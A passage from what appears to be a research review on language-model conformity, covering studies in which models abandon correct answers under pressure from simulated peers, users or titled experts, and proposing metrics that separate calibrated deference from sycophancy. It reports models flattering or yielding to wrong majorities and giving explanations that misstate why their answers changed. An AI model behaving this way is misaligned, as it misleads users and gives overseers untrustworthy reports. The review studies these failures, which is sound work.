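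They suggest two reasons for the gap. The peers gave no explanations, and a bare letter may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer without helping it solve a question it missed. Questions that a model initially missed are also likely to be harder. A third reason is the baseline. In the mixed panel, the correct answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so models already tend to keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. Harmful revision therefore starts low and has more room to rise than beneficial revision, which starts high.

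The average also hides very different models. In the table, the last column divides the harmful rate by the beneficial rate.

| Model | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 1.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 1.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | 1.22 |

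Qwen2.5-7B copies its peers, so after the second round it is about as accurate as they are. This raises its accuracy if they are better than it is and lowers it if they are worse. Gemma-2-9B rarely changes its answers, so it keeps most of its correct answers and almost all its mistakes. Neither model distinguishes good peers from bad ones. A model that did would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second.

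Given this ratio, peers have to be more accurate than the model to help it. Suppose a model is misled and corrected at the average rates, is right on 70 of 100 questions, and has peers that always agree with each other. If the peers are also right on 70, there might be 15 questions on which they could mislead it and 15 on which they could correct it. The model would lose about 9.4 correct answers and gain 7.7. If the peers are right on 80, with 10 chances to mislead it and 20 to correct it, it would lose about 6.3 and gain 10.3. The net gain would be four correct answers, compared with ten if the model always copied its peers.

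A harmful revision can be a reasonable response to misleading evidence, so these results don't show that the models reasoned badly. If a model is 99% confident in one of two options, and six independent peers that are each right 70% of the time all choose the other, its confidence should drop to 38%. The prompt doesn't reveal that the researchers have rigged the panel. The harmful revision rate therefore measures the loss of truthfulness, but not whether the deference was justified. Still, a model with well-calibrated confidence would be less sure of its wrong answers and so give them up more readily than its correct ones, whereas three of the four models gave up their correct answers more readily.

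Some revisions have little to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed about 44%.

Peers can also make models' errors more alike. When a model's first answer was wrong and all six peers agreed on a different wrong answer, the model switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. Letting models see each other's answers before they vote can therefore correlate their errors and make the vote less informative.

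In some conditions, Qu and colleagues gave a peer a title such as "team leader" or "research director". With one such peer in the mixed panel, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, and beneficial revision fell slightly, from 32.7% to 30.4%. They then increased the number of titled peers from one to five, while the remaining peers backed the opposite answer. This raised the rate at which models moved towards the titled peers' answer by about 30 percentage points when that answer was correct and 28 when it was wrong. The titles may not explain much of the rise, because each step also moved a vote from the other side to theirs. But the models were about as responsive to wrong answers as to correct ones.

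### Does asking the model to think help?

Qu and colleagues also tried two common prompts meant to make models more careful. One asked for step-by-step reasoning in both rounds. The other added a third round, in which the model reconsidered the whole conversation and could change its answer again. The figures below are averages over panels with and without a titled peer.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
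|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection in a third round | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both prompts made models harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's first argument stays in the conversation, and a model that has argued for a wrong answer seems to stick with it. Even when every peer gave the correct answer, the share of initially wrong answers that stayed the same rose from 27.4% to 50.3% with step-by-step reasoning. This comparison is imperfect because reasoning in the first round also changes which questions the model initially gets wrong. Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answers. It was a poor filter, undoing 48% of harmful revisions but also 30% of beneficial ones.

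Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found much the same trade-off in a larger study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, which tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They define resistance as the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers all give a wrong answer, and receptivity as how often it changes a wrong answer to the right one when its peers are all correct. They tried five prompts that demanded an immediate answer, including one of their own that told the model to change its answer only if it could name a reason. Average resistance and receptivity under these prompts fell close to a straight line, so a gain in one came with a loss in the other. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a reflection prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and reduced receptivity by 15.3.

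Step-by-step reasoning was a partial exception. In the MMLU subjects where these models could reliably work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it raised one but lowered the other, like the rest. This pattern is consistent with reasoning helping only where it supplies new evidence.

### The same answers without the peers

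Hu and Qu (2026), two of the first study's researchers, then tested the answers without the peers in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Between the model's first and second answers, they inserted six lines that each read "The answer is X", under a heading that said only that the text had appeared before the final answer. Other conditions attributed the same claim to numbered people, named people speaking casually, or a panel of expert professors. The baseline was a plain re-ask that told the model to double-check and answer again.

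They used the same questions and six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model gave to each option instead of relying on a written reply. The wrong lines named the wrong option that the model had ranked highest.

| What the model saw | Harmful revision, wrong lines | Beneficial revision, correct lines |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, plain re-ask | 10.3% | 7.6% |
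| "The answer is X", no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people, speaking casually | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Even when no speaker was named, the wrong answer caused harmful revision in two thirds of cases. Attributing it to an expert panel raised that rate by 12.9 points. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on reduced the effect in four of the six models and increased it in the other two.

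The two columns also weaken the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with the plain re-ask, the lines without a speaker raised harmful revision by 56.2 points and beneficial revision by 55.5. The two rates are within four points for every type of source. Much of the gap in the first study therefore seems to come from its baseline.

Results from an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, suggest that peers can even correct larger models at a higher rate than they mislead them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which has 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or careful reading. Each model answered the questions alone and, separately, after seeing answers from six peers. The paper lists how often peers corrected and misled seven open-weight models, and six of the seven adopted correct answers more often than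 wrong ones. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its mistakes and gave up 28.9% of its correct answers, and for Llama 3.1 405B the figures were 29.0% and 10.0%. The small Qwen2-7B copied almost everything (98.7% and 95.3%). BenchForm doesn't test how often models change their answers when simply asked again, so some of the corrections may be chance. Even so, the two larger models seemed to tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

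### Social conformity or credulity?

Hu and Qu's result could mean that models adopt whatever answer appears in the prompt, whether or not a group endorses it. Several of their checks support this. Harmful revision fell to 15.2% when the lines named an option that did not exist, such as "(E)" in a question with four options, so the answer named has to be a real option. Rewording each line made almost no difference. Placing the wrong answer in a retrieved reference document raised the rate to 80.4%, about the same as the expert panel, and even a "corrupted log" produced a rate of 67.7%.

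Repetition was not necessary for harmful revision either. In a smaller test with two of the models, the rate of harmful revision was 91.6% after a single unattributed line and 74.7% after six identical ones. It was 51.3% with one named speaker and 62.7% with six who agreed.

A model could still treat a line with no named speaker as coming from the user, though, because the line arrives in the same prompt as the instruction to answer again, and the model is trained to defer to users. That would explain why crediting the line to "Person 1" often weakened its influence. It would also fit another test with the same two models, in which describing the source as an unrelated random string reduced harmful revision from 97.0% to 52.0%. However, 52% is still high for a random string, so misplaced deference to the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

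A model may also conform more when told that others will see its answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted the anonymous booth of the 1955 experiments. They gave 12 open-weight models simple visual tasks, such as matching a colour, after other participants had named the wrong option. One version of the prompt said that the model's answer would stay private, and the other said that the participants would see it. Across 100 paired wordings, most models moved further towards the group in the public version. The participants' answers were equally good evidence in both versions, so this difference counts as normative influence in the limited sense that applies to models.

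The two findings are compatible, because a model can be generally credulous and also respond a little to its audience. But they change how to read older experiments in which a model was shown a wrong majority and every change of answer was counted as conformity to the group. The loss of accuracy in those experiments is real whatever its cause, and a system that passes answers between models will have the same loss. But the experiments cannot show that the group caused it unless they include a version without a speaker. The ratio of 66.5 to 79.4 also isn't the share of the expert panel's effect that is due to credulity, because a model that would have yielded to the bare text might yield to a panel for a different reason.

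Asking a model why it changed its answer may not reveal the real reason. Hu and Qu collected 3,578 explanations of harmful revisions and had another language model classify them. Where there had been no speaker, 95% of the explanations were arguments from the content of the question, and only 1.4% were honest descriptions of reconsidering the answer. When Weng and colleagues asked similar questions of two models that had conformed, Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. These explanations may well be untrue, but that alone does not make them dishonest, since a model may lack accurate information about why its answer changed.

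### How many peers, and whether they all agree

Bellina and colleagues used only images that each model matched correctly when alone. Models were more likely to name the wrong option when more participants had named it, and for some models the probability came close to certainty. For most models it kept rising up to ten participants, but for a few larger ones it levelled off after three or four, as it tends to in people. The effect was much stronger when the two colours were hard to tell apart.

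In Hussain and Nielbo's study, the share of correct answers that switched to the peers' answer depended on the number of peers and on what they said:

| Peers | MMLU | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, bare answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
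| Four wrong peers, brief reasons | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models discounted peers who claimed to be certain, which is sensible when nothing backs up the claim. Short reasons made a wrong answer slightly more persuasive. Some of the correct answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo separately analyzed the answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. With four wrong peers, models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

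One correct peer helped in this study, and Bellina and colleagues found that a correct minority of a fifth markedly reduced conformity, while an even split almost eliminated it. But dissent doesn't always help. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-72B gave up about 30% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimous and 39.9% when one of the six dissented. They suggest that a lone dissenter may increase conformity, but they do not establish why.

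Weng and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a peer's track record, as another benchmark, KAIROS, does. In one version, peers answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In another, they did the reverse. No one told the model which earlier answers were right. Across five large models, including GPT-4o, wrong peers overturned an average of 23.5% of correct answers when they had no history and 31.3% when they had a good one. That increase is reasonable, because a good record is a reason to trust a peer.

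After the bad history, the peers gave the correct answer, which the model had also given when alone, yet the model got 47.2% of these questions wrong. Weng and colleagues count these errors in their "conformity rate", but they are closer to the opposite of conformity. The model seems to have noticed that the peers were unreliable and overreacted by abandoning its own correct answers because the peers shared them. Avoiding an answer can be rational if its source is usually wrong, but the model could also solve these questions itself.

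### Peers of the same kind

A model's peers may be copies of it, models from another company or people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) tested whether labelling peers as members of the model's own group or of another one changes how often the model adopts their wrong answer. The test used 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and questions that each model had answered correctly alone. Each model then saw seven participants give the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time.

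| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed AI assistants somewhat more than unlabelled participants. They followed human participants less and members of their own model family more, but both differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Arbitrary group labels produced the largest drop, although being in Group Green is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Credulity alone does not easily explain this, since the answer was the same under every label.

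One correct peer made little difference when it came from the same group as the wrong majority. When a peer from the other group contradicted the model's own group, the model followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate without group labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. Soffer and colleagues did not test correct majorities, so their results do not show whether models also accept good corrections more readily from their own group. Doing so would still be a poor habit, because models from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes.

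Bellina and colleagues found nearly the opposite about AI peers. Their models conformed less when the prompt called the participants "chatbots" than when it called them "participants". The wording may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant and that the others were "like you", while calling the others "chatbots" presents them as low-status sources and doesn't say whether the model is one of them. Until someone varies status and group membership separately, it is too early to say that models favour other AIs.

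The 13.3% is a reason to treat all of these figures with caution. Three of the models in this study were also in the first one, where two of them gave up 95.5% and 79.6% of their correct answers. In this study, every model except Llama-3.2-3B adopted the unlabelled majority's answer at most 16.9% of the time. The questions overlap, and both studies used unanimous groups of similar size. But Soffer and colleagues started a fresh conversation without the model's first answer, told the model to be "precise and confident", and counted only moves to the majority's answer. Small changes in procedure evidently affect the results a great deal, so no single rate describes how conformist a model is.

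### Larger and newer models

Size alone does not protect a model from being misled by its peers. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the rate of switching to wrong peers' answers was unrelated to the number of active parameters, but it was lower in models that were more accurate on their own (a correlation of −0.64 with MMLU accuracy). Weng and colleagues found that larger models within a family kept more of their correct answers. Yet GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, still abandoned 24.4% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, and 37.9% when those peers had previously been right.

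There is very little evidence on the frontier models of 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to fill in a missing word in a sentence, such as what a plain-looking soup surprisingly turned out to be. The task has no single correct answer, so it can't be used to measure harmful or beneficial revision rates.

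Each model first filled the gap 100 times in its own words. It then chose repeatedly from four options, first alone and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often. When the model had often produced that word itself, it chose the word 22 percentage points more often after one participant picked it, and 49 points more often after ten did. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model's favourite competed with a word it had never produced, the average increase was 30 points if the two words were close in meaning and zero if they were far apart.

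So these models still follow a group, but only towards answers that were already plausible. Switching to another good word for a soup does no harm, but a plausible alternative on a factual question may be a common misconception or the result of a small calculation error. This experiment cannot show whether the models would follow a group towards one of those.

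## How can a model's answers show whether its deference was justified?

The two revision rates show whether other answers made a model more or less accurate, but not whether following them was reasonable. To judge that, a tester has to compare the change with something else, such as how sure the model was beforehand or how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule. Several research groups have built such measures using only models' answers and stated probabilities. In most of their experiments, the other opinion comes from a user or an invented colleague. Models exchange messages in only two of the studies below.

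### Uncertainty before the disagreement

A model that is unsure of its answer has more reason to listen than one that is sure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test, which they call MUSE. They first ask a model the same ten-option question up to 100 times, with enough randomness for its answer to vary. If p(a) is the share of samples that pick option a, the entropy of the answers is

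H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is zero when every sample picks the same option, 1 bit when the samples split evenly between two options, and 2 bits when they split evenly between four.

The testers then cut the question down to four options, including the correct one, and let the model choose. Next they suggest a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask the model to choose between its own answer and the new one. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model takes the suggestion. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models with 24 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table shows two of the question sets, economics (from the MMLU-Pro benchmark) and medical diagnosis.

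| Model | Economics, samples unanimous | Economics, samples split | Diagnosis, samples unanimous | Diagnosis, samples split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0% | 60.6% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 29.1% | 39.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5% | 21.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4% | 21.4% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
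| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |

Guo and colleagues call a switch "pure sycophancy" if the samples were unanimous and "uncertainty-driven conformity" if they were not. They conclude that tests that count every switch overestimate sycophancy. They are right, but the correction is small. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 9.9% of the economics questions, which implies that its samples were split on only about 4% of them, or roughly 35 questions. About two thirds of its switches therefore happened when its samples were unanimous. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives about 70%, and its figure for split samples is based on around 30 questions.

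The label "pure sycophancy" is also too strong. A model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer in every sample, so unanimous samples show only that it is consistent. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the diagnoses it gives unanimously, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time suggests the only other possible diagnosis. The model's answer then has a 27% chance of being correct, so the model should switch despite its unanimous samples. To tell such a justified switch from sycophancy, a tester would need to know how accurate the model is when its samples agree, but MUSE is designed not to measure whether the first answer was correct.

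The same problem affects two follow-up experiments. Models generally switched more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. They also switched more often when the suggestion was the wrong option they had picked most often during sampling. Both tendencies could be weaknesses, but a calibrated model would also give more weight to an expert and to an option it already found plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the second pattern for outside sources in general, finding that models more often adopt an error they were already inclined to make.

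Every suggestion in MUSE is wrong, so the test can't show whether a model accepts good suggestions more readily than bad ones. A model that weighs each suggestion carefully but is sometimes fooled could switch answers as often as one that gives in at random. The suggestions also come from a user, and training may have taught the model to defer to users.

### Distance from the Bayesian answer

A switch rate also ignores changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask the model for probabilities instead. For an outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and a piece of evidence E, such as both sides being willing to compromise, the model states how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it ought to state for X once it knows E:

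P*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) ÷ [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) (1 − P(X))]

The test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its own estimates, so it needs no answer key. Atwell and colleagues could therefore use questions that may not have one. They asked models to predict how conversations would end, and to judge whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was socially acceptable.

The model gives its probability for X under three conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt says that E is known to be true. In the third-party condition, it says that a named person believes X because of E. In the user condition, "I" replaces the name. The descriptive metric is the change in log-odds from one condition to another. From third party to user, it is

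log[P_user ÷ (1 − P_user)] − log[P_third ÷ (1 − P_third)]

The normative metric is the change in error. For each condition, the researchers take the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average of (P* − P)² over all questions. They then subtract one condition's error from the other's:

ΔRMSE = RMSE_user − RMSE_third

An invented example shows why both metrics are necessary. A model assigns a claim a probability of 40%. It raises this to 55% after a neutral report, or to 70% when the prompt attributes the same report to a teammate. The descriptive metric for the extra 15 points is 0.65, whatever the correct probability is. If the report justifies 75%, the attribution reduces the model's error from 20 points to 5. If the report justifies only 60%, the attribution increases the error, from 5 points too low to 10 points too high.

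The next table gives the descriptive results when each model stated its probability once. The last two rows show one of the models after fine-tuning.

| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
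| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B after BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

A change of 0.62 would take a model from 50% to 65%, while 0.07 would take it only to 52%. All six original models shifted more for the user than for the third party. This is good evidence of deference to users, because only the name differed between the two prompts. The comparison between the neutral and third-party prompts is harder to interpret, because the neutral prompt presents E as a fact, whereas the third-party prompt mentions it only as somebody's reason. A weak response to the third party could therefore reflect doubt about E. This matters for peers because the named third party is the closest thing to a peer in the experiment.

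The effect on error was small and mixed. From the neutral to the user condition, RMSE changed by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the increases in the two Llama models were statistically significant. Atwell and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the user's opinion had pushed the model's probability up. Error rose when the neutral probability was already above the Bayesian answer and fell when it was below. The first result is true by construction, because raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. The second is informative, because the increase could have badly overshot the Bayesian answer but mostly did not. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't treat this improvement as good reasoning, since the model got closer to the Bayesian answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

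BASIL's main weakness as a test of deference is that P* takes E into account but leaves out the opinion. If the teammate is a good judge who has seen more than the report mentions, the model should go beyond P*, but BASIL would count this as an error. The same formula could address this if the peer's answer replaced E and the model stated how likely the peer would be to give that answer if the answer were right and if it were wrong. This would measure whether the model's deference matches its own view of the peer's reliability. That view could still be mistaken, and small models may not state such probabilities consistently. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the six models' RMSE ranged from 0.20 to 0.45.

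Atwell and colleagues also used their standard to train Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. For BayesSFT, they took the 200 neutral answers closest to P* from each of the three tasks and trained the model to give those answers in all three conditions. BayesDPO is a version of direct preference optimization that shows the model two candidate probabilities and marks the one closer to P* as preferred. Both methods reduced the model's Bayesian error.

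BayesSFT removed most of the extra weight the model gave to the user's opinion, but it made the model much more responsive to the third party's. When five stated probabilities were averaged instead of using one, the total shift from neutral to user rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. The training target is also questionable for peers, because the model learns to state the same probability whoever holds the opinion. A model that learned this perfectly would ignore reliable peers too.

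Another measure avoids the problem by using questions on which the other person's opinion should not affect the answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote over 11,000 messages about 349 factual claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and removed messages that contained new evidence. For each message and each reply, other models estimated the expressed probability that the claim was true. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

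Their results cover much newer models. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest among the flagship models. At 28, a model that would express 40% confidence in a claim to a user who seems 20% convinced of it would express about 60% to one who seems 80% convinced. All the models scored higher when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. So a model that corrects a false claim in conversation may still build on it when given a task, which is how models often receive material from each other. The score can't be applied to peers unchanged, though, because zero is the right score only if the other party's opinion has no value as evidence, and the opinion of a peer that makes different mistakes has some.

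### Weights on private and public information

If the prompt gives the reliability of every source, a tester can calculate exactly how much the model should defer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong et al., 2025) does this with an experiment from behavioural economics. In the medical version, the model plays a clinician who must choose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, which start out equally likely. It is given one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, each described as human or AI. The symptom and each diagnosis point to the correct disease 66.7% of the time. The signals are right 55% of the time in the legal version and 70% in the investment version.

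As in the weighted vote described earlier, a signal that is right with probability q should move the log-odds by log(q/(1 − q)). In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to the models' stated confidence:

log-odds of the answer = w₁ × private signal + w₂ × human advice + w₃ × AI advice

A Bayesian would give all three a weight of 1. A weight below 1 means that the model moves too little for that source, and a weight above 1 means that it moves too much. These are the averages for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1:

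| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Private signal | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Medicine | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Law | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

The models gave too little weight to all the evidence in two of the tasks, and too much weight to other people's opinions in the third. When the evidence cancelled out, a Bayesian would have been indifferent. The models followed their private signal 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in medicine and 40% in law. Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely on the crowd in a way that resembles normative influence.

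The excess in the legal task is smaller than it looks, because a weight of 1.55 on a signal barely better than chance doesn't move a model very far. For example, if the private signal favours acquittal and two advisers favour conviction, the correct probability of conviction is 55%, and the fitted weights give about 61%. The same weight would be a much bigger problem if the advisers were 90% accurate, but the experiment included none that were.

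It is also unclear what caused the excess. Accuracy and subject changed together, so the models might rely on colleagues in legal cases for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. They might also handle probabilities close to 50% badly, although that would not explain why they underweighted the private signal in the same task. The prompts did not vary the social situation, so calling the cause "normative" is a guess. Still, this is the most direct method here for measuring calibrated deference, because it separates following others from following them too much. But it leaves out part of peer influence, because the prompt supplies the private signal as a fact instead of having the model work out a judgement that it might then stick to.

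### Answers in public and in private

To test for normative influence directly, an experimenter has to change the social situation and leave the evidence alone. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did so with a question that has no correct answer. The model is one of 20 participants voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigns it a private preference, such as the apple, and then reports that several others prefer the banana. The conformity rate is the share of votes that go to the others' choice. The researchers changed a sentence or two at a time:

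| What changed | Versions compared | Models that conformed more in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Publicness | Named ballot or secret ballot | 4 of 6 |
| Evaluation | Vote counts in a performance review or does not | 5 of 6 |
| Relationship | Regular teammates or people the model will not meet again | 4 of 6 |
| Information | The others have seen the room or have not | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes affect only the social situation, while the fourth gives the peers relevant knowledge and so tests informational influence. GPT-5.1 didn't respond to a named ballot alone but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the four changes, including the better-informed peers. Llama 3.1 70B followed the others every time in the named ballot, so a continuing relationship couldn't increase its conformity.

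Bito and colleagues also gave six models a record of earlier meetings in which everybody had sided with one speaker. Four of the models then followed that speaker more often on the fruit. In another version, a different speaker wore a shirt of the same colour as the popular speaker's. Three models followed this speaker more, one followed less, and two never conformed. The shirt's effect is weak evidence, but a model that defers to a speaker because of a shirt's colour is clearly not responding to how reliable the speaker is.

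These results show that an audience can change a model's vote. It is less clear that this is a fault, because the choice of fruit has no consequences and giving way to colleagues may simply be polite. A vote is also not a claim about what one prefers, so voting against a preference is not a false statement. Since the prompt assigns the preference, the model may not treat it as something to defend. The researchers ran each prompt 120 times, but for five of the six models they used a temperature at or near zero, where a model gives nearly the same output every time. The repetitions therefore add little evidence, and the results may depend on a handful of wordings.

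A stronger test is to ask a model a factual question and record two answers, one for the group and one that no peer will see. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, did this in real discussions between models. They looked at rounds in which a model's last private answer differed from the majority's public one. The withholding rate is the share of these rounds in which the model publicly states the majority's answer. Among the rounds where it does, the internalization rate is the share in which its private answer now matches the majority's too. A model that withholds without internalizing publicly says B while still answering A in private (case 3 in the opening table). One that internalizes has changed its mind, either with good reason (case 2) or too readily (case 4).

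Across nine models, an instruction to value cohesion raised the withholding rate. Models that reason before answering voiced dissent more often, but when they did go along with the majority, their private answers also moved to it more often. A lower withholding rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model defers less. Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answer as a measurement and don't claim that it is what the model believes.

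In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), models' public answers were more truthful than their private ones. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and three of them were told to keep arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other seven for a private answer. Averaged over six models and three datasets, these seven gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. When they gave the false answer privately but didn't endorse it publicly, they were mostly non-committal or ignored the claim. When their private answer was still true, they publicly endorsed the false one 2.3% of the time.

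There was almost no case 3 here and a great deal that looks like case 4. A test that looked for models agreeing more in public than in private would have missed nearly all of the damage. The private answers call for some caution because the prompt told models to use both their own knowledge and the discussion, which could invite a summary of what others had said. However, Huang and colleagues report that the false answers persisted when they asked models for their own view.

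The benchmark in *Phantom Consensus* (2026) adds a third question about what the model thinks its peers privately believe. A model may defer to a group view that no member holds, and comparing its public and private answers would not reveal this. The benchmark also includes neutral public text as a control, for the same reason that conformity experiments need a version without a speaker.

### Reliable peers and repeated ones

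Calibrated deference should also depend on who the peers are. The BenchForm experiments showed that a peer's earlier answers affect how much a model trusts it, and that models can overreact to a bad record. Most other experiments vary only how the peers are labelled. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was correct half the time, whoever it came from. When nine experts were wrong, models followed them on 36.5% of reading questions and 39.0% of multi-step reasoning questions. When nine language models were wrong, they were followed on 16.0% and 15.5%. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

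The models had no information showing that these experts were no better than chance, and real experts usually are better. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a title, not how well they track reliability. Zhong and colleagues found no difference between human and AI advisers when the prompt gave both the same experience and accuracy, so labels may matter most when the model has no better information about the adviser. But other cues may sometimes outweigh stated reliability. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) cites a finding that base models give a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability.

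*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models that judge news claims. Two of them became more convinced of a claim when more reports or more outlets carried it, but could not reliably tell whether the reports were independent. A table showing where each report came from helped Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash more than an instruction did, while neither had any effect on phi4. Removing copied reports made Llama 3.2 better at rejecting copied lies, but also reduced the share of true claims the model accepted by 10 percentage points, because repetition had been persuading it of those too.

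Counting each source only once would also be a mistake. By the formula given earlier, three reports from one source are worth 1.5 independent reports if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) therefore compares models with an exact Bayesian answer, in a setting where two sources each produce three reports and the dependence between the reports varies. It points out that telling a model to avoid double counting can make it discount evidence too much. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence.

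### Signatures of the two kinds of deference

Each measure compares deference with a different standard. For each measure, the table lists the results expected under calibrated deference and under sycophantic conformity, along with the closest evidence from peers.

| What the tester looks at | Calibrated deference | Sycophantic conformity | Tested with model peers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | Switches more when its answer is less likely to be right | Switches even when its answer is very likely to be right | Simulated peers only; MUSE used users |
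| Peers' track record | Gives more weight to peers that have been accurate | Responds to titles or popularity, whatever the record | Simulated peers, in BenchForm |
| Peers' independence | Gives copied answers little extra weight | Moves further with every repetition | Mainly with news and other reports, not peers' answers |
| Reasons or bare assertion | Moves more for reasons that hold up when checked | Moves for any assertion, or for any reason however poor | Simulated peers, with short reasons for wrong answers |
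| Public and private answers | Gives the same answer in both | Agrees more when peers can see | Yes, in real discussions between models |
| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Close to it, with no consistent error in either direction | Beyond it, on the peers' side | Simulated advisers labelled as AI; BASIL used users and named people |

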